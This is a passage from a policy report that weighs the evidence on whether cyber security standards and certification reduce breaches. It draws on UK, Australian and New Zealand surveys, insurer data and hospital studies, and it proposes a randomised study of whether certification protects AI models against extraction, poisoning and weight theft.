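The British government's surveys are much larger. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned IFF Research to telephone 350 businesses in January and February 2024 for its *AI Cyber Security Survey Report*. The businesses came from nine sectors, and all were using AI or considering it. Among those already using it, 47% had no specific arrangements for AI-related risks and 14% had not considered cyber security for AI, according to IFF Research's *AI cyber security project showcase* (2025). The results helped to shape the UK's code of practice on AI security.

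More recent figures come from DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official survey with interviews between August and December 2025. Intertek's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/2026* reports that about 31% of businesses and 25% of charities were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24% of the businesses and 27% of the charities had practices or processes to manage the specific cyber security risks of AI. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, a third of the businesses had no plans to introduce any.

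About half of British businesses surveyed in 2024 seemed to have arrangements, compared with a quarter in late 2025, but the two figures cover different groups, so the drop doesn't show that businesses became less careful. The 2024 figure covers businesses in selected sectors that already used AI. The later one also includes businesses that were only considering AI, and they have little reason to write rules for a product they haven't bought.

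Even a "yes" is hard to interpret. A business could truthfully answer "yes" because it tells staff not to put customer records into a chatbot, which is a sensible rule but does nothing to prevent data poisoning or model theft. The surveys are good evidence that most businesses with an interest in AI lack even basic arrangements for it, but they don't measure how many of the rest have controls that work against attacks on models.

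### Figures from security companies

Security companies publish more dramatic numbers. CyberCX, which sells security testing in Australia and New Zealand, found a severe vulnerability in 50% of its tests of AI systems and 26% of its tests of web applications, according to a summary of the *CyberCX 2026 Hack Report* (2026). The AI systems' problems included prompt injection, agents with too much power and missing content filters.

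These figures come from tests rather than from people's opinions of their own security, which is an advantage. But the company tested only systems whose owners hired it, and owners may be more likely to do that when a system is new or worries them. A company that sells tests also benefits when the results look alarming, and it decides what counts as severe. The comparison suggests that AI systems tend to reach testers in a worse state than web applications, but it doesn't establish that half of all AI systems have a severe flaw.

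Across all types of test, the same report attributes about two-thirds of severe findings to two causes: configuration and patching, and identity and access. Both are among the fundamentals that New Zealand's NCSC tells agencies to fix first.

### New Zealand's self-assessments

Government agencies in New Zealand first reported against the Minimum Cyber Security Standards between 1 November 2025 and 30 April 2026, as part of their annual PSR reporting. Under NCSC's *Minimum Cyber Security Standards Guidance 2025* (2025), an agency answers "yes", "no" or "partial" for each requirement and can add a comment.

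An agency can answer "Partial" if some of the requirements are in place, or if it isn't meeting them but has work planned. An agency that has multi-factor authentication on most of its systems and one that has only a project to introduce it could therefore give the same answer. Unless the agencies add comments, whoever combines the returns can't tell the two apart.

The guidance never mentions AI. Even a perfect score would therefore not be evidence that an agency protects its models against poisoning or extraction.

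The public can't see the scores because the NCSC makes them available only to mandated agencies with access to the reporting tool. The New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS), which runs the PSR, reported that it had piloted the new self-assessment tool but that most of its own performance information is classified (NZSIS, 2025). In June 2026, after the first returns were due, GCSB and NZSIS's *Briefing to the Incoming Minister 2026* (2026) described the improved reporting as more standardised and robust, but included no results in that description. The NCSC plans to use the returns to decide whether its minimum level is high enough, so officials may already know much more than the public does.

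There is a reasonable case for secrecy, because a list of agencies with poor patching would help attackers. Australia avoids this problem by publishing combined results in the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) Assessment Report 2024–25*. Australia also plans to pilot checks of agencies' answers, because its officials recognise an "optimism bias" in self-assessment, according to IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*.

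Australian audits suggest that such checks are worthwhile. In one, reported by FST Media, four agencies had assessed themselves incorrectly, which they blamed on how they had interpreted the requirement's scope. Most of the agencies had also assessed a whole system or environment without specifically checking the finance and personnel applications running on it. An agency could overlook an AI model in the same way if it assessed the cloud platform and assumed that the result applied to everything on it.

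In New South Wales, 59% of agencies had no independent assurance of their self-assessments, according to IDM's *NSW Government's Digital Defences Found Wanting*. The auditors also found that agencies weren't reporting non-compliance when an outside provider ran a security control. This reporting gap would matter a great deal for AI because most agencies buy it as a service.

*Half of New Zealand agencies miss email security bar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint checked more than 200 state organisations and found that only half had set DMARC, a protection against forged emails, to the strict level the government requires. The check took place about a month before the October 2026 deadline. Proofpoint sells email security, so it gains from publicising the shortfall. But DMARC settings are public, so the count doesn't rely on agencies assessing themselves, and anyone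 can repeat it.

With an agency's permission, testers could run similar checks from outside on some AI controls, such as query limits and hidden confidence scores. The NCSC could add a few questions about such controls to the self-assessment and test a sample of the answers. It would learn more from this than from another general question about whether an agency manages its risks.

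## Whether compliance goes with fewer breaches

Testing a sample of agencies' answers would show whether they apply their standards, but not whether those that do suffer fewer breaches. Researchers, insurers and governments have looked for that link in conventional security, with mixed results. In most of their studies, it is hard to separate the effect of a standard from the effect of the kind of organisation that chooses to follow it.

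### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Some of the most quoted evidence comes from Cyber Essentials, a British scheme that certifies organisations for five basic controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body verifies the answers. The Plus version adds independent testing. New Zealand's ten minimum standards overlap considerably with these five controls.

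According to the UK NCSC, which cites the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate, certified organisations have a 92% lower chance of claiming on cyber insurance. In a speech the UK government published for the scheme's tenth anniversary, a minister treated this figure as proof that the scheme works. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) quotes an earlier figure of 80%, based on 2022 claims, for organisations with the same policy.

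Fewer claims don't necessarily mean fewer breaches, though. IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* explains that the free policy is for organisations with a turnover under £20 million and pays at most £25,000. A certified firm might forget that it has this policy, or claim on a larger one instead. An uncertified firm must have got its insurance some other way, perhaps because it expected to need it. Either of these would reduce certified firms' share of the claims without preventing any attacks.

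The reliability of the 92% figure also depends on the number of claims. If certified firms made one claim and an equally large group of uncertified firms made 13, the figure would still be 92%, but the true reduction could be as small as about half.

For DSIT's evaluation, consultants surveyed 606 current or former users of the scheme and 516 organisations that had never been certified. The evaluation didn't try to count breaches, because attacks can be rare and victims may not disclose them. Among the users, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. The consultants weighted the never-certified group by size and location but couldn't match the two groups in other ways.

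Users also thought they would probably have applied the controls without the scheme, rating the likelihood between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10 on average. If they were right, certification changed little. DSIT suspects some overconfidence, and one large business told the consultants it had found 500 to 600 computers near the end of their supported life only because of Cyber Essentials.

In another survey that DSIT cites, 50% of certified organisations said someone had targeted them in the past year, compared with 24% of those never certified. DSIT's explanation, that certified organisations notice more attacks, is more plausible than the idea that certification attracts attackers. If it is right, self-reported attacks are a poor way to judge the scheme.

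### Testing the controls on paper

Such, Ciholas and colleagues (2019), in *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, assessed the Cyber Essentials controls against known software flaws rather than reported attacks. They drew 200 flaws at random from 10,488 and studied four small or medium-sized firms, including a web developer and a hotel business. Of the 200 flaws, 137 affected at least one firm. The controls would have fully dealt with 95 of these (69.3%), partly dealt with 40 (29.2%) and missed two (1.5%). In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm would have had to wait for a supplier to release a fix.

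The researchers assumed that the firms applied every control almost perfectly, including installing patches on time. They also left out insiders, phishing and targeted attacks. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, add that attackers don't pick flaws at random, and that only about 5% of known flaws are ever exploited. The share of flaws a control addresses can therefore be very different from the share of attacks it stops.

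Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, reconstructed 45 real breaches and identified points where controls could have protected the victims. Their findings help designers decide where to put controls, but can't show how much less often organisations with those controls get breached, because every organisation in the sample was a victim.

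### What insurers have found about individual controls

Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies of organisations facing real attackers, 11 from industry and seven from universities. The studies tested 128 variables against outcomes such as insurance claims, ransomware and infected devices. Reducing the attack surface (the services and settings that an attacker can reach) and patching quickly were the two practices most consistently linked to better outcomes.

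The insurance broker Marsh compared clients' answers to a questionnaire with their later claims. The table gives some of the results, as reported by Woods and Seymour. A higher number means claims were rarer among organisations with the control.

| Control | How many times less likely a claim was |
|---|---|
| Hardening (closing unneeded services and tightening settings) | 5.58 |
| Managing administrators' access | 2.92 |
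| Monitoring computers and other devices | 2.23 |
| Staff training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

Marsh looked at one control at a time, so a firm that hardened its systems and also did everything else well would make hardening look more effective than it is. Insurers' reports often leave out details of their methods, and industry studies don't consistently give their sample sizes.

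A large relative difference can also be small in absolute terms. The insurer At-Bay found that 0.19% of firms running Microsoft Exchange made a claim, compared with 0.07% of those using Google's cloud email. That is 12 fewer firms per 10,000. The firms that had moved to the cloud may also have differed in other ways.

Microsoft found that multi-factor authentication cut the risk of compromise for individual accounts by 99%, but in Marsh's data claims were only about 30% less common among organisations that used it. Woods and Seymour suggest that inconsistent use could explain the difference. If an agency protects 490 of its 500 accounts, an attacker can still target the other ten. Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation applies a control matters more than whether it has the control, so rules requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk.

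That conclusion may go too far, since a rule can also specify how to apply a control, and someone can check that firms do so. In an Israeli study they cite, 80% of firms reported an attack in the previous year, against 42% of those with six basic controls, though the firms themselves reported both their controls and their attacks. But the argument is still a reason to doubt a yes-or-no certificate, and self-assessments as coarse as New Zealand's.

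### ISO/IEC 27001 and hospitals

Evidence on ISO/IEC 27001 is less useful, because some of the research measures investors' reactions instead of breaches. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value of the firm* examined 111 certification announcements and found that share prices rose more than expected. Investors might have anticipated fewer breaches, but they might also have thought the certificate would win contracts. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) also uses market reactions to study certification.

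A thesis by Pandey compares certified and uncertified organisations using 40 major breaches, but a sample containing only breaches can't show whether certification lowers the risk of one.

In DSIT's evaluation, 42% of the 53 organisations certified to ISO/IEC 27001 but not to Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the five basic controls. An organisation can evidently hold a management-system certificate and still lack some of the controls that the insurance studies support.

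Studies of American hospitals use better outcome measures. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) analysed 243 hospitals, allowing that breaches and compliance might affect each other. In hospitals with mature security operations, breaches reduced compliance, but compliance had no effect on actual security. The study's main weakness is that it measured compliance by the hospitals' own perception.

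A later study, *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018), compared hospitals that had formally declared they met the requirements of a federal programme for electronic records with similar hospitals that hadn't. The first group had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term but didn't continue to improve the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and later fell. The main difficulty in interpreting the results is that the early rise could mean hospitals were detecting more mistakes. The study found no link between these declarations and malicious breaches by insiders.

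The largest of these studies, by Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), covered more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. Hospitals with more security systems did not have fewer breaches overall. In Mendoza College of Business' *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows*, Angst says that hospitals benefited only if they adopted security practices substantively instead of symbolically, and that the benefits took time. A symbolic adopter might be a hospital that buys monitoring software to satisfy an auditor but has nobody to read the alerts. The researchers used a statistical model to sort hospitals into these two groups, so the result depends on how well the model captures what staff did.

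### How a useless certificate can look protective

Careful firms are probably more likely to get certified, and they would have fewer breaches even without certification. Suppose there are 1,000 firms, half careful and half careless. Each year, 2% of the careful firms and 10% of the careless ones have a breach. Certification doesn't change either group's breach rate, but 80% of careful firms get certified and 20% of careless ones do.

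| | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firms | 400 firms, 8 breaches | 100 firms, 2 breaches |
| Careless firms | 100 firms, 10 breaches | 400 firms, 40 breaches |
| All firms | 500 firms, 18 breaches (3.6%) | 500 firms, 42 breaches (8.4%) |

Certified firms have 57% fewer breaches, but buying a certificate would not lower a careless firm's 10% chance of a breach.

Woods and Seymour cite a study of insurance data in which 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A second login step doesn't restore encrypted files, so the more likely explanation is that firms with multi-factor authentication are better run in general and also keep usable backups.

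Selection can only produce a limited difference, however. In the example, the difference would be 80% even if every careful firm got certified and no careless firm did. For selection alone to produce the 92% difference in British insurance claims, the least careful firms would have to be at least 12.5 times as likely to claim as the most careful. That is more than twice the largest ratio in Marsh's data. So unless the differences in who holds the insurance and who uses it are very large, Cyber Essentials probably does prevent some claims, though the data don't show how many.

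Whether selection matters also depends on the decision being made. A ministry choosing between two suppliers only needs to know which is less likely to have a breach, and a certificate can help show that even if getting it didn't make the supplier more secure. A government deciding whether to make certification compulsory needs to know whether it would reduce breaches at firms that wouldn't choose it themselves. A certificate also becomes a weaker sign of good security when it is compulsory, because careless firms get certified too. In DSIT's survey, 35% of users said their main reason for first getting certified was that government contracts required it.

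Breaches can also lead organisations to improve their security, which hides the benefit of controls in a one-off survey. According to the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), organisations that had suffered a harmful incident were more likely to have improved their adherence to the five Cyber Essentials controls by the next interview. A survey done only at that point would show good controls alongside a history of breaches. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) studies the same reaction by comparing firms hit by ransomware with similar firms that weren't.

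### Comparisons that could separate the two

Researchers can get around selection when something other than a firm's own carefulness decides whether it has to comply. One opportunity arises when governments introduce the same rule at different times. A difference-in-differences study then calculates

effect = (change in breach rate where the rule applies) − (change where it doesn't yet apply)

Suppose the breach rate falls from 6% to 4% in a state that requires certification and from 7% to 6% in a state that will require it later. The estimated effect of the requirement is a fall of one percentage point, because the rate would probably have fallen by the other point anyway. This assumes that breach rates in the two states would otherwise have followed the same trend.

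This kind of study has been possible with American laws that require firms to disclose breaches, because states passed them at different times between 2003 and 2018. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) used the staggered dates in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* and found no fall in the number or size of breaches. Kesari (2024) also used the dates, but measured reports of identity theft and separated the laws by their provisions. Requiring firms to notify state regulators cut reports by about 10%, while basic disclosure requirements had little effect. These laws require disclosure and not security controls, so the studies don't show whether standards work. They do show that researchers can study such rules without relying on firms that chose to comply, and that a rule's provisions can matter more than whether the rule exists.

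*What Work?*, a 2021 dissertation by Grindal, examined security rules by comparing the trend in reported breaches before and after four American interventions. Three had no visible effect. The fourth, New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial firms, was followed by about 27 fewer breaches in the next year. This is some of the best evidence that a compulsory standard can work, but the comparison cannot separate the regulation's effect from that of anything else that changed for those firms at the same time.

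A cut-off can serve the same purpose. If a government required certification for contracts above $1 million, suppliers with contracts of $1.05 million would have to comply and those with $950,000 would not, although the two groups are otherwise similar. If the breach rate changed sharply at $1 million, differences in how careful the suppliers were would be an unlikely explanation, unless suppliers had kept their contracts small to avoid the rule.

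New Zealand introduced its Minimum Cyber Security Standards for all mandated agencies at the same time, so no agencies started later to serve as a comparison. The proposed rules for critical infrastructure could still start at different times in different sectors, which would allow that comparison. But they would cover only about 200 organisations, so halving the yearly breach rate from 2% to 1% would reduce breaches from about four a year to two, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

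### What carries over to AI

The studies described here count claims, reported breaches, infected devices and similar events. None of them counts model theft, data poisoning or another AI-specific attack, so applying their results to AI depends on an argument about how each attack works.

The argument is strongest for weight theft, which RAND found to be mostly ordinary intrusion, so controls that reduce intrusions in general should reduce it too. Google found that device-based login checks stopped 76% of targeted attacks on accounts. If 40% of attempts to steal the home insurer's pricing model began with a stolen password, the same check would cut successful thefts by about 30%, assuming the attempts were otherwise equally likely to succeed. The real reduction would be smaller because some blocked thieves would try another route.

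The other likely thief is an employee who already has access. Kwon and Johnson found no link between hospitals' declarations of compliance and malicious insider breaches, and Such and colleagues left insiders out of their test. A certificate is therefore weak evidence that an insurer has protected its model from an analyst who is about to join a competitor.

Compliance could raise or lower the risk of AI supply-chain attacks. Better protection of credentials should help, but quick patching, one of the two best practices in Woods and Seymour's review, increases the risk from malicious updates like LiteLLM's. If an insurer found fewer claims among policyholders that patch quickly, that would mostly reflect attacks on old software, which quick patching helps prevent.

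The argument fails when someone extracts a model through permitted queries or poisons it through outside data. The measured benefits of hardening, patching and multi-factor authentication come mostly from keeping intruders out, but in the earlier examples, the people who copy the housing agency's model or file false cases are authorised users. Counts of claims and reported breaches would also leave out any attack the agency didn't notice.

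Compliance could plausibly still be a useful sign for a customer choosing a supplier, because an organisation that takes patching seriously might also count queries to its models and check odd training data. But it would have to know about the attacks first, and APRA's findings give a reason to doubt that good general security extends to AI. The large financial firms APRA reviewed probably have far better general security than most organisations, and they still hadn't adapted it to AI.

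### A study that would test this

Whether authorised testers succeed in a fixed exercise is a better outcome measure than actual attacks on models, which are probably rare and often go unnoticed.

The researchers would recruit organisations that run their own models and have no security certificate. They would offer half of them, chosen at random, paid help to get certified to ISO/IEC 27001 in the first year, with the model and its training environment in scope. The other half would get the same help a year later. Before the second group started, testers who didn't know which group an organisation was in would attempt three attacks:

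- **Extraction:** using one ordinary account for 30 days, train a copy that agrees with the model on at least 90% of realistic test inputs.
- **Poisoning:** submit 20 harmless, specially marked false records through the normal channel and get at least ten into a test copy of the training data.
- **Weight theft:** starting with the login of an employee outside the model team, copy a dummy file stored beside the weights.

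If the argument above is right, certification should make the third attack fail more often and have little effect on the first two. Random assignment spreads careful organisations across the groups, although those that volunteer may be more careful than average.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the approximate number of organisations needed in each group is

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

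where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with certification. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The rates in the table are assumptions.

| Outcome | Without certification | With certification | Organisations per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any serious breach in a year | 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| Actual model theft in a year | 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 |
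| Testers' success at one attack | 80% | 60% | 80 |

Correcting for three separate tests raises the last figure to about 105. If 30% of the organisations offered certification didn't complete it, the average difference between the groups would shrink from 20 percentage points to 14, and the study would need about 205 per group, or 410 in all. New Zealand probably doesn't have that many suitable organisations, so it would have to run the study with Australia or settle for detecting only larger effects.

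The results would apply only to the attacks the testers tried. If the study found no effect on extraction, that would be evidence that certification doesn't help only if the margin of error were narrow. The researchers could add a third group of the same size that also applied the Australian ISM's controls on queries, training data and imported models, to measure what the GCSB would gain by adding those controls to the NZISM.
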